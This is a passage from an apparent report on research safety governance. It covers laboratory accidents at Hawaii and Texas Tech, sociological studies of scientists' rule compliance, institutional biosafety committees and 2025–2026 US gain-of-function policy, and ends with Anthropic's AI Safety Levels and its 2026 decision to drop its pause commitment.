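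The programme's outside safety reviewers recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, because the Navy had judged that this amount could injure someone but not permanently. The two Texas Tech PIs chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratory. So PIs can be stricter than outside experts once they take a danger seriously, but these two put their limit in writing only after an accident.

### The explosion in Hawaii

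On 16 March 2016, Thea Ekins-Coward, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, lost an arm when a gas tank exploded. She was growing bacteria that feed on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tank held all three gases already mixed, so one spark was enough to make the hydrogen and oxygen explode.

The fire department reported that there had been a minor explosion inside a smaller tank the day before. Ekins-Coward had also felt static shocks when she touched the equipment, and the PI had told her not to worry about them. Investigators from the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, which UCLA had set up after Sangji's death, concluded that static electricity had probably ignited the gas.

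The PI was an expert in growing bacteria, but the main danger came from storing the gases together. Someone who regularly worked with hydrogen would probably have kept it apart from the oxygen until just before use. The university's safety staff had inspected the laboratory that January, but a general inspection is a poor way to find a design flaw in one experiment. The investigators blamed a failure to recognise and control the danger of the gas mixture, and called for better risk assessment before work starts. The state's workplace regulator fined the university $115,500.

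### Missing guidance and unreported accidents

Part of the problem at Texas Tech was that the university had copied a federal OSHA standard meant mainly for poisons and other health hazards. The standard requires employers to train people about fires and explosions, but not to evaluate those hazards before an experiment. For example, Texas Tech required written procedures for chemicals that cause cancer but not for explosives.

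The Chemical Safety Board also found that no one had written a comprehensive guide to evaluating hazards in research laboratories. Chemical companies had a 550-page manual with 12 methods, but it was for plants that make a limited number of products under well-defined conditions. The main handbook for laboratories listed useful questions without explaining how to tell when an experiment needed advice from someone more experienced. The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Chemical Society to write a guide for laboratories, which it later published. The guide's methods include checklists and structured "what if" questions. Asking what could happen if they made 100 times as much might have been enough for the researchers at Texas Tech to identify the hazard.

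OSHA updated the advice attached to its standard in 2013, according to the Federal Register (2013), but employers do not have to follow it.

Nobody knows how many such accidents happen. The Chemical Safety Board had preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents from 2001 to 2011, but there was no national system for reporting them. In 2012 the Center for Laboratory Safety, Nature Publishing Group and a software company surveyed about 2,400 scientists. Although 86% thought their laboratories were safe, almost half had been injured at work. More than a quarter of the junior researchers had been injured and not reported it to their supervisor.

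The respondents were volunteers, and the injuries ranged from animal bites to inhaling chemicals, so the survey can't give a reliable rate of serious accidents. The unreported injuries are still a problem for any system that relies on the PI, because the PI can't correct problems without hearing about them.

In 2014 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Safe Science*, a report on university chemistry. It argued that safety is part of doing science well, so professors should lead on it as they lead on research. They should analyse hazards when they plan an experiment and encourage students to report near misses without fear of punishment. Universities should provide enough money for safety and consider professors' safety records when deciding promotion, tenure and pay.

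Considering safety in tenure decisions would at least give professors a career reason to care about it, which neither inspections nor training does. But if a department counts reported accidents against a professor seeking tenure, students may feel pressure not to report them. It would be better to judge whether the professor supervises new people, keeps procedures up to date and acts on reports.

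### Should the professor or the safety office decide?

A safety office can't manage a lab's safety for the PI, because research changes too often for an outsider to approve every step and a yearly inspection covers about one working day in 250. Close central control could also encourage professors to treat safety as someone else's responsibility, which DOE wanted to avoid when it put line managers in charge.

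But a PI with sole authority judges the risks of work that he or she wants finished. PIs also travel, as Harran often did, and students work in their absence. In 2009 a UCLA safety committee called for a "top-down culture of safety" with more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab study stresses safety*.

The accidents suggest a compromise: the PI plans the work but needs a second opinion on certain changes. At UCLA and Texas Tech, people were making more of something dangerous than they had before, so a rule requiring an experienced person to check any large increase would have applied to both. In Hawaii, the PI needed advice from a specialist in another field. Berkeley Lab, which the University of California also runs, already handles its work plans roughly this way.

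There is little evidence on whether the reforms have reduced injuries. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2015) records that the board accepted Texas Tech's new chemical hygiene plan and training in June 2015, but a better plan does not prove that people work more safely. Injury reports would not settle the question either, because they are as hard to compare between universities as between DOE's laboratories.

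Serious accidents have continued, and the one in Hawaii came after all the main American reports. In China, explosions killed three students at Beijing Jiaotong University in 2018 and two people at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2021. The Chemical Safety Board's future has been uncertain since 2025, when the White House proposed ending its funding. If the board closed, universities in some states would still have workplace inspectors, but they would lose the federal agency that examined how Texas Tech ran its laboratories as well as the injured student's mistakes.

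## Why scientists resist safety rules

Two months before the fire that killed Sheri Sangji, a UCLA inspector reported that people in her laboratory were not wearing lab coats, but nothing changed. Managers often blame such lapses on scientists' arrogance, as officials did at Los Alamos in 2004. The sociologist Susan Silbey, the organisational researcher Ruthanne Huising and their colleagues spent years watching scientists and safety staff at work. They found some arrogance, but also rules that did not fit the work and inspectors who did not understand it.

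### A university under orders

Much of this research took place at an elite American university with more than 400 laboratories, which the researchers call Eastern University. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it for five days and recorded over 3,000 violations. The agency and the university considered all but one minor. The major violation was that laboratories followed no common practice and nobody could tell who was responsible for what. Silbey's *Why do laws need to be practical?* (2019) describes one laboratory that was a model of good practice and another that had uncapped bottles, unlabelled waste and students without safety glasses.

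In a 2001 court settlement, the university admitted no wrongdoing but promised to build a safety management system within five years. The EPA normally allows one year. The new system made scientists and their departments responsible for compliance, which had been the job of specialists in radiation, chemicals and other hazards. The university also hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories twice a year and persuade researchers to correct problems. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but much less training than the specialists.

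*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) follows the system from 2001 to 2007. The research team sat in on meetings, worked in laboratories and interviewed staff. They also traced more than 30 questions about compliance from when someone first asked them until they were answered.

### Rules that do not fit the work

The coordinators had a checklist item on whether researchers stored chemicals "appropriately" when not in use. It did not define appropriate storage or specify whether a bottle was "not in use" after five minutes or several hours. Scientists also wanted to know how much of a corridor they had to keep clear, because a city inspector had recently emptied a building over blocked corridors. A safety specialist replied that he judged each corridor separately and could not give a number. Most of the specialists doubted that the coordinators could ever do this kind of work, and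 avoided them.

Huising and Silbey identify four practices that the coordinators used when they had to find their own answers. The main example is the question of what scientists may pour down a laboratory sink.

The first practice is "narrating the gap", or comparing experiences of how the work differs from the rules. An administrator had set up weekly meetings partly so that the coordinators could complain about professors. The coordinators used the time to compare the advice they had received, much of which conflicted. One had heard that laboratories must sterilise animal waste with bleach, but also that bleach must not go down the drain.

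The second is "inquiring without constraint", which means asking anyone who might know, whatever their job. A coordinator's spouse explained that a 10% bleach solution was strong enough for blood. Laboratories were soaking blood for anywhere from 1 to 30 minutes, and the coordinators asked around and settled on 20. Some scientists were pouring chemicals into sinks in their fume hoods because they believed equipment in the basement purified the waste. A coordinator who knew someone in the facilities department went to find out where the pipes led.

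The third is "integrating pluralistic accounts", or fitting these partial answers together. One old building once had its own treatment plant, and several from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Later renovations removed some tanks and disconnected others, but scientists who changed buildings kept their old habits and taught them to their students. The specialists gave different laboratories different advice without explaining that it depended on the plumbing.

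The last is "crafting pragmatic accommodations", which means agreeing on a rule close to the law that people can follow. The coordinators got the university to put a sticker above its laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. Everything else had to go into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they thought more people would follow a simple, cautious rule. They could still adjust the rule for a laboratory with special drains.

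Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. Staff keep the work close to the legal requirements by learning how the people, buildings and departments depend on one another. The coordinators had enough free time to investigate, their managers mostly left them alone, and they knew the EPA would return. The EPA returned in the seventh year and lifted the court order. It accepted that laboratories did not follow every rule all the time, because the university could now detect and correct the lapses.

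Senior managers praised the best coordinators as talented individuals and did not notice that the coordinators had solved the problems as a group. Another university could therefore copy Eastern's manual and software and still miss the teamwork that had made them work.

### Time and professional pride

Eastern's biologists and chemists worked in adjoining buildings with many of the same hazards, and together produced about 70% of the campus's hazardous waste. The two departments responded quite differently to the new system, although Silbey had expected responses to depend on each laboratory's risks and how its professor ran it.

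The biologists complained mostly about time. When the university presented the system to them, the first professor to speak asked why they couldn't just refuse. Open resistance ended when the university offered to pay for coordinators to handle the extra work. Biology and chemistry got four of the first five posts. The biologists wanted their coordinator to have the central administration's authority, because they doubted that someone on the department's staff could tell a senior professor that a laboratory was dangerous. By her second month, the coordinator was dealing with crises and changing hazardous practices with little resistance. But the biologists still saw safety as a demand from outside science that they could delegate to someone else.

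The chemists objected out of professional pride. They said that they already managed safety and did it better than the university could. Their department had responded to OSHA's 1990 laboratory standard by setting up its own inspections, in which a professor and a graduate student visited every group unannounced twice a year. The chemists had lost respect for inspectors who criticised how they used chemicals without understanding the chemicals' properties. One chemist told a biologist that people could not be "scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another".

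The university gave each department its own coordinator and a partner in the central safety office. The biologists expected the central partner to lead, while the chemists expected their own coordinator to lead. Chemistry also kept its own inspection forms and training. Even so, its first coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy with having so little authority, and the department went through several people before it accepted one.

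Silbey thinks the difference comes partly from history. Chemists have protected their laboratories against fire and fumes for centuries and have long had close ties with industry, while molecular biology is a young science. Biology laboratories also tend to have permanent managers and technicians who can take on safety work. Chemistry laboratories rarely have such staff.

This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two departments at one university. The accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech both happened in chemistry departments, so being a chemist is not enough to ensure safe work. Pride probably helped at Eastern because the chemists backed it with inspections by people who understood the work.

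### What an inspector cannot see

Outsiders may also find the work itself hard to judge. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) draws on 17 months in which Joelle Evans spent about two and a half days a week in a 41-member bioscience laboratory at an unnamed American university. Evans and Silbey used 33 interviews and 230 events involving safety, from spills to training sessions, to identify 33 recurring safety practices, and compared each with the official rules.

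The rules dealt mainly with harm to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists also worried about contaminating their experiments and about whether they could trust their colleagues. They followed a rule most reliably when it helped with all four concerns.

| How scientists behaved | Practices | Concerns involved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always complied with a regulation or a laboratory rule | 15 | All four | Recording each use of radioactive material |
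| Decided case by case whether to follow a regulation | 6 | One to three | Wearing a lab coat |
| Used their own methods where regulations gave no detail | 9 | Two or three | Opening and closing tubes quickly to limit toxic vapour |
| Complied mainly for inspections | 3 | One | Keeping the tops of shelves clear |

Scientists sometimes wanted a regulation, and the radiation log shows why. One researcher found a radioactive spill in a shared oven, but nobody had signed the log. He emailed the whole laboratory, and people began to wonder whether they were safe. The person responsible eventually came forward and had to repeat the training. The log exists so that the university and the government can track radioactive material, but the scientists cared about it because they could not see radiation and needed to know what their colleagues were doing.

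Experienced scientists wore lab coats only for work they considered particularly dangerous, and their colleagues took a coat as a warning to keep away. An inspector who saw a scientist without one could not tell whether the scientist had judged the risk correctly or just forgotten the coat. One scientist complained that some colleagues wore all the required layers but then carried tubes of virus across the laboratory to a shared centrifuge, risking a spill.

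He had a point, but the custom put pressure on newcomers, who were least able to judge the danger. Those who always wore coats looked inexperienced, and senior colleagues joked that coats were for when you were cold. The laboratory's senior scientist did make newcomers wear them in the room with the most hazards. Sangji was also new to her laboratory, and she was not wearing a coat when the fire started.

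The yearly inspection changed behaviour only briefly. Before it, the senior scientist went round with a stick marked at 18 inches, the clearance that fire rules required between the shelves and the ceiling. After the inspectors left, the boxes gradually came back. He thought inspections every three or six months would keep the place tidier.

### High-status offenders

Status is harder to deal with, because a university depends on its most successful professors. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, call academic laboratories "intractable governance sites" and describe one university's attempt to stop its professors from ignoring the rules. Safety managers struggled to get laboratories to change after a reported breach, because the university shielded professors from the consequences. Huising and Silbey also ask whether this protection might itself provide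 a margin of safety. It could if support staff correct the problems a professor ignores, but it also gives the professor less reason to change.

*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) tested the effect of status using inspection records from 236 laboratories in nine departments of an unnamed university in the eastern United States. Tenured professors led 182 of the laboratories. Inspectors recorded 5,057 violations between 2006 and 2010, or about 6.6 per laboratory per year. Each laboratory had the same inspection team every time, which used a standard form, so changes of inspector do not explain the results.

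The table shows the main differences in violations per year. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The paper measures funding on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts its estimate into the effect of a tenfold increase in funding.

| Comparison | Difference in yearly violations | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured professors | 2.3 more | Below 1% |
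| The same, adjusted for department, laboratory size, publications and the professor's background | 2.9 more | Below 5% |
| The same, also adjusted for research funding | 0.8 fewer | No clear difference |
| Professors with ten times as much funding, with the same adjustments | 1.5 more | Below 5% |
| The same laboratory with ten times as much funding | 1.8 more | Below 10% |
| The same laboratory when its funding is in the top 5% instead of the bottom half | 5.6 more | Below 1% |

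Basbug and colleagues conclude that both tenure and money matter, but their figures give much stronger evidence for money. Tenured professors had larger budgets, and the effect of tenure disappears once the analysis controls for budget.

There is more than one possible explanation for why better-funded laboratories had more violations. A professor with a large grant may feel free to ignore inspectors, or may have bought more chemicals and equipment, which give inspectors more to find. The adjustments for staff numbers and publications only partly solve this problem. The records also count an untidy bench and a faulty fume hood as one violation each, so they do not show whether rich laboratories were more dangerous.

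The evidence that some professors knowingly let problems continue comes mainly from 105 interviews with safety staff. Some professors denied that the rules had anything to do with their work, some disputed the findings, and some delegated the repairs to a student or laboratory manager and took no further interest. One professor, whose laboratory had the same problems for several years, eventually explained that he had seen the reports but "didn't think they were important". These are the inspectors' accounts, and the professors might have described some of these events differently. The paper stresses that such professors were a small minority.

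Sending scientists more reports did little, and an email from a junior inspector could make matters worse. One professor who had ignored his reports for years began to ask questions only when a committee in his own department stepped in, and his laboratory still needed reminders after that. When a department head repeatedly skipped his yearly online training, a coordinator sat with him for two hours while he completed it, and he suggested better ways to handle biological waste. This worked, but no university could do it for every professor.

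The university's strongest threat, made in a third warning letter, was to close the laboratory and tell its federal funders why. Staff said professors always responded to this letter. The university had closed laboratories for fraud and financial misconduct, but the researchers found no record of it closing one over safety, so the threat may work only until a professor ignores it.

### Compliance, accidents and tolerated breaches

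These findings come from American research universities, and Silbey calls Eastern atypical even of those because it was so rich and prestigious. Basbug and colleagues note that their records date from the early years of a new system and that industrial laboratories might differ. A company can dismiss a senior scientist more easily than a university can dismiss a tenured professor, but it may be just as reluctant if the scientist brings in a lot of money.

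The studies also measure whether people followed the rules, and it is unclear how closely this relates to accidents. Eastern had a relatively low accident rate and no record of toxic spills when the EPA found the 3,000 violations there. The coordinators satisfied the EPA, but that does not show that fewer people got hurt afterwards.

The hardest problem is telling a sensible accommodation from a breach that everyone has got used to. The sink sticker was a written rule, more cautious than necessary, and anyone could check whether a laboratory followed it. The custom about lab coats was unwritten and looser than the regulation, and the scientists who benefited from it decided when it applied. The bioscience laboratory also kept pipettes for sucking up liquid by mouth, which the rules prohibited. The scientists did not hide them from inspectors because they did not expect anyone to enforce the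 ban.

Skilled workarounds can also hide a problem that someone should fix. The same laboratory stored hazardous waste in its only chemical fume hood, which made the hood impractical and even dangerous to work in. One technician still used it to add pure phenol, a toxic chemical, to her tubes. She did the next step at her open bench because she and the researcher overseeing the experiment agreed that the diluted phenol was less toxic, and she closed each tube as fast as she could. Evans and Silbey present this as expertise, and she was clearly skilled. But when people are willing to do this work at the bench, the laboratory has less reason to move the waste or buy a second hood.

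## Institutional biosafety committees

Universities set up institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) to review certain genetic and pathogen research before it begins. The technician who added phenol to tubes at her open bench did not need anyone's permission, but she would normally have needed an IBC's approval to put a new gene into a virus. The system grew out of a pause that scientists imposed on their own research.

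### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is known as recombinant DNA, and to copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

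In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They had no evidence that such work had hurt anyone. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. Nobody could enforce the pause, but scientists seem to have observed it.

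About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They could not estimate the risk, so they ranked experiments by the harm each might plausibly do and matched the precautions to the ranking. Scientists could resume most work, but the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets. They also included biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which offer some protection even if someone drops a flask.

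The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but most of the people who set the precautions wanted to do the experiments.

In June 1976 NIH turned these ideas into the NIH Guidelines, which applied to the research it funded and required institutions to set up committees. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it. The city then made the Guidelines binding on all such research there, whoever paid for it. Congress considered a similar national law but never passed one.

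The feared epidemics did not happen, and over the years NIH relaxed the rules and left more decisions to local committees. NIH (2018) proposed ending its national advisory committee's role in human gene therapy and biosafety, and NIH (2019) amended the Guidelines after receiving 43 comments.

### What the committees decide

Each committee needs at least five members who between them can judge the risks of the research. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Institutions that do high-containment research also need a biosafety officer on the committee.

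The committee starts from the pathogen's risk group, which depends on how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. It then chooses a containment level, called a biosafety level, for the work. (Some AI companies have borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels for their models.)

| Risk group | Example | Usual biosafety level | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not known to make healthy adults ill | Laboratory strains of *E. coli* | 1 | Ordinary bench, hand washing |
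| 2, disease that is rarely serious | Seasonal flu | 2 | Restricted access, a ventilated cabinet for work that creates splashes or mist |
| 3, serious disease that doctors may be able to treat | Tuberculosis | 3 | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, a cabinet for all open work |
| 4, serious disease that doctors usually cannot treat | Ebola | 4 | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets |

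A microbe's risk group and biosafety level usually match, but the required level also depends on the work. A scientist who sprays a group 2 bacterium into the air may need level 3 precautions. The committee can raise the level on its own but needs NIH's approval to lower it, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules.

The Guidelines sort experiments by how much review they need. Both NIH and the local committee must approve a few kinds, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it, when it could not acquire that resistance naturally. Most genetic work on disease-causing microbes needs only the local committee's approval before it begins. Scientists can start some low-risk work as soon as they notify the committee, and much routine gene copying in harmless bacteria is exempt. NIH (2024) added requirements for gene drives, which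 spread a genetic change through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would.

If a scientist starts work without approval, NIH can suspend or end the project's funding. It can also cut off funding for the institution's other recombinant DNA research, which gives university administrators a reason to confront a professor they might otherwise leave alone. But this broader penalty would hurt many scientists who had done nothing wrong, so NIH would find it hard to use except in a serious case.

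### A hypothetical application

Suppose a virologist wants to give a seasonal flu virus a gene that makes infected cells glow, and then infect mice with the modified virus. She fills in a registration form that describes the virus, the gene, the protein it makes, the people who will do the work and the rooms they will use, and she proposes biosafety level 2.

The biosafety officer visits the rooms and notices that the research group will spin tubes of virus in a shared centrifuge, where a broken tube could spray virus into the air. At the committee's next meeting, an outside member asks what would happen if an infected mouse escaped. The committee approves the work on condition that the group uses sealed centrifuge lids, opens them only inside a cabinet and keeps the mice in closed cages. A separate committee reviews the animals' welfare.

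Six months later, she wants to replace the virus's surface protein with one from H5N1, a deadly bird flu. Her approval doesn't cover this, so she has to apply again. The Guidelines call for level 3 with extra precautions. The committee can judge whether her laboratory provides them, but it is less well placed to decide whether anyone should make such a virus.

### How the system has failed

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. Some had not met for years. Others could not produce any minutes, although providing them on request was one of a committee's simplest duties. The group opposed much of the government's biological defence research, and missing minutes do not prove that nobody reviewed the work.

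The group's next discovery, at Texas A&M University, was more serious. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the bacteria. Blood tests that year also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to Q fever. The law required the university to report these cases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not do so until the Sunshine Project obtained its records in 2007. The CDC then suspended all the university's work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most strictly. In 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine.

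Universities learned from the suspension that hiding an infection could have far worse consequences than reporting it. But the CDC acted under the select agent law, not the NIH Guidelines, and it learned of the cases because an outsider had asked for the records.

Federal laboratories also had lapses in 2014. In June, CDC scientists sent live anthrax bacteria to laboratories that were not equipped for them, potentially exposing about 75 workers. Nothing had grown on the scientists' test plates after 24 hours, so they thought a chemical treatment had killed the bacteria. A week later someone found bacteria growing on a plate. Nobody fell ill. The CDC blamed the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff. A biosafety committee would have asked to see such a plan.

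A few weeks later, workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room, and two contained live virus. A committee could not have found the vials by reviewing proposed experiments, because nobody planned to use them. Finding them earlier would have required a search of the freezers and storerooms.

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported combining the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells, with the rest of an early strain of the virus. In mice bred to be highly vulnerable, the early strain killed every animal, the combined virus killed 80%, and Omicron killed none.

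Officials at the NIH institute that funded some of the laboratory's work said the researchers should have consulted them first. The university replied that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, that NIH had not directly paid for it, and that it had not made the virus more dangerous. The new virus was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the early strain, so this last claim depended on which of the two it was compared with. Federal policy asked funders to review work that they could reasonably anticipate would enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. But funders could review only the work they knew about, and the researchers and their university had decided that they did not need to consult NIH.

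### The case for local review

The strongest argument for local committees is that their members know the researchers and their laboratories. A reviewer in Washington could have read the flu application carefully and still not known about the shared centrifuge. A local committee can often approve work within weeks and can visit the laboratory again if something changes. Members who work in similar laboratories may also be harder to ignore than the inspectors whom the chemists at Eastern University had stopped respecting.

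Defenders also point out that in fifty years nobody has traced an outbreak among the public to a recombinant organism from an American laboratory. This is encouraging, but it may be largely because most recombinant DNA turned out to be less dangerous than people feared in 1974. Containment equipment also protects people even when a committee has not done its job.

The record could also be incomplete. An infection is counted only if a doctor recognises it, someone connects it with the laboratory and the institution reports it. Brucellosis can look like flu, and a laboratory strain of flu may look no different from the flu already circulating. As with rare disasters at DOE's laboratories, a clean record is weak evidence of a low risk. Even with a 2% chance of an outbreak each year, there would be a 36% chance of fifty years without one.

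### Research that escapes independent review

Companies that receive no NIH support do not have to follow the Guidelines, although some do voluntarily. The select agent law also covers private laboratories, but only those that hold a listed pathogen or toxin. The Association of Public Health Laboratories' *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative* notes that most of the association's members do no NIH-sponsored research but still handle very dangerous pathogens under the select agent programme. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into advanced biology, many of which would work outside the usual safety rules.

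Some institutions hire a company to run their committee. A hospital that takes part in a single gene therapy trial may have no virologists, and a commercial committee that reviews such trials every week may do a better job than a group of local volunteers. But the hospital pays the company and can choose a more lenient one next time.

Conflicts of interest are also common inside universities. Members cannot vote on their own projects, but they might vote on a friend's project or that of a professor who will soon review theirs. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. It would bar members with any conflict of interest from the decision but let them count towards the quorum. On a five-member committee with a quorum of three, two members could then approve a colleague's project.

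Committees have the most difficulty with dual-use research, which could help people but which someone could also misuse. A biosafety committee is good at assessing whether a virus might escape from a laboratory, but it may have no member who can judge whether a published method would help a terrorist. Its members are also scientists, who generally believe in publishing results. In 2011 two research groups found ways to make H5N1 flu spread between ferrets, and the public argument over whether to publish the methods began only after the groups had finished the experiments.

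### New rules for dangerous pathogen research

Until 2024, the main federal policy on dual-use research covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The government published a much broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, said the new policy would place substantial added burdens on researchers and their institutions.

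On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. NIH withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy. Universities had already prepared for that policy, and it was unclear how they should apply the new order to current projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

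The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resist treatment and changing which species it can infect. Agencies may fund research that could have such an outcome but does not meet the definition of dangerous research after a national review.

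The flu researcher's plan to use an H5N1 protein would probably need this review, if the policy did not ban it. She would first have to state in writing whether her proposal might meet either definition. If she said yes, she and a university panel of at least five scientists would assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid creating a more dangerous virus. A single national body, with experts in fields such as medicine, security and ethics, would advise the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.

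This gives someone outside the university a say in the kind of decision that caused the dispute in Boston. But the university panel helps write the assessment, so it is not a fully independent check. The policy also only encourages universities to include local residents. The national body depends heavily on researchers to identify their own risky work. Funding agencies check the researchers' statements, and the body may audit up to 25% of the proposals that researchers declare safe, so a wrong answer that the agency missed would have at least a 75% chance of escaping the audit.

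A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years, and so can the university. The threat should make people more careful, but it may also lead them to avoid useful research that comes close to the definition of dangerous work. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

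Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virology, took the opposite view in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He welcomed the decision to judge uncertain cases individually because no list can cover everything scientists might try. He is right about lists, but the Boston case shows how easily people can disagree about whether a virus has become more dangerous. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria, which would at least help different reviewers reach the same answer.

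The ban covers only federally funded work. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must look for similar work funded by others and report it each year to their main federal funder. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the full U.S. Senate in September 2025, would set up a Life Sciences Research Security Board, but it mainly covers government-funded research.

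Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. Projects that NIH has already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the national body and the guidance are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### Public minutes and NIH's draft policy

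NIH has also made the committees' ordinary work easier to see. Institutions must post the approved minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. NIH publishes the rosters that institutions file, which list members' names and roles. The Sunshine Project had to write to hundreds of institutions for this kind of information. Anyone can now check whether a committee meets, although members may say less when they know the minutes will be public.

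In September 2025, NIH began a wider review of its biosafety rules (NIH, 2025), which led to the draft policy of August 2026. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Most laboratory work that could harm human health, including natural pathogens and toxins, but not modified plants |
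| Approval of lower-risk work | The full committee, where approval is required | One member or a small group for some kinds of work |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | The committee decides for risk group 2, and for higher groups if NIH has already approved similar work |
| Incident reports | Significant incidents go to NIH, and the public can request the reports | The most serious go to NIH within 24 hours, and institutions post all reports online |
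| Registration | A yearly update on the committee | A written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve at least every four years |

Under the present system, putting a harmless gene in a weak virus may need review, while work with a much more dangerous natural virus does not. The broader coverage would correct this. Letting one member approve simple projects would give the committee more time for difficult ones, but that member would have to recognize applications that only look simple, as with the cat litter at Los Alamos.

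Universities may be reluctant to record minor accidents if they have to publish every report. NIH proposes to offset this with a national centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses and remove names from them. NIH promises not to use the reports against an institution's funding unless the event caused an infection or a release into the environment. It published the proposal the day after DOE removed its common accident-reporting order from Fermilab's contract.

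The draft would cover all biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project, but it would still not bind a company that receives none. NIH planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026). Public comment closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after publication, so in December 2026 the committees still work under the old Guidelines.

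## AI companies: biosafety-style levels and the stoppages of 2026

Biosafety committees match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the microbe. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, adopted a similar scheme in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels based loosely on biosafety levels.

### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as chess programs. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. Anthropic first used level 3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

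A biosafety committee usually knows which microbe a scientist wants to use before the work begins. Anthropic had to at least partly train a model before it could test which safety level applied, so it needed a rule for models that turned out more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In that case, the company wrote, its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development in all three company policies it compared.

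Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic lowered no existing safeguards but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the levels only in an appendix of notes. The main chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and reports on the risks of the company's models.

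A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to tying itself "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Flexibility is reasonable if the company set its thresholds in the wrong place, as it easily could have in 2023. But competition was always the most likely reason for wanting to break such a promise, and a promise that doesn't hold under competition offers little protection. Kent wanted physicists to set their risk limits in advance for much the same reason.

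### Who can stop work

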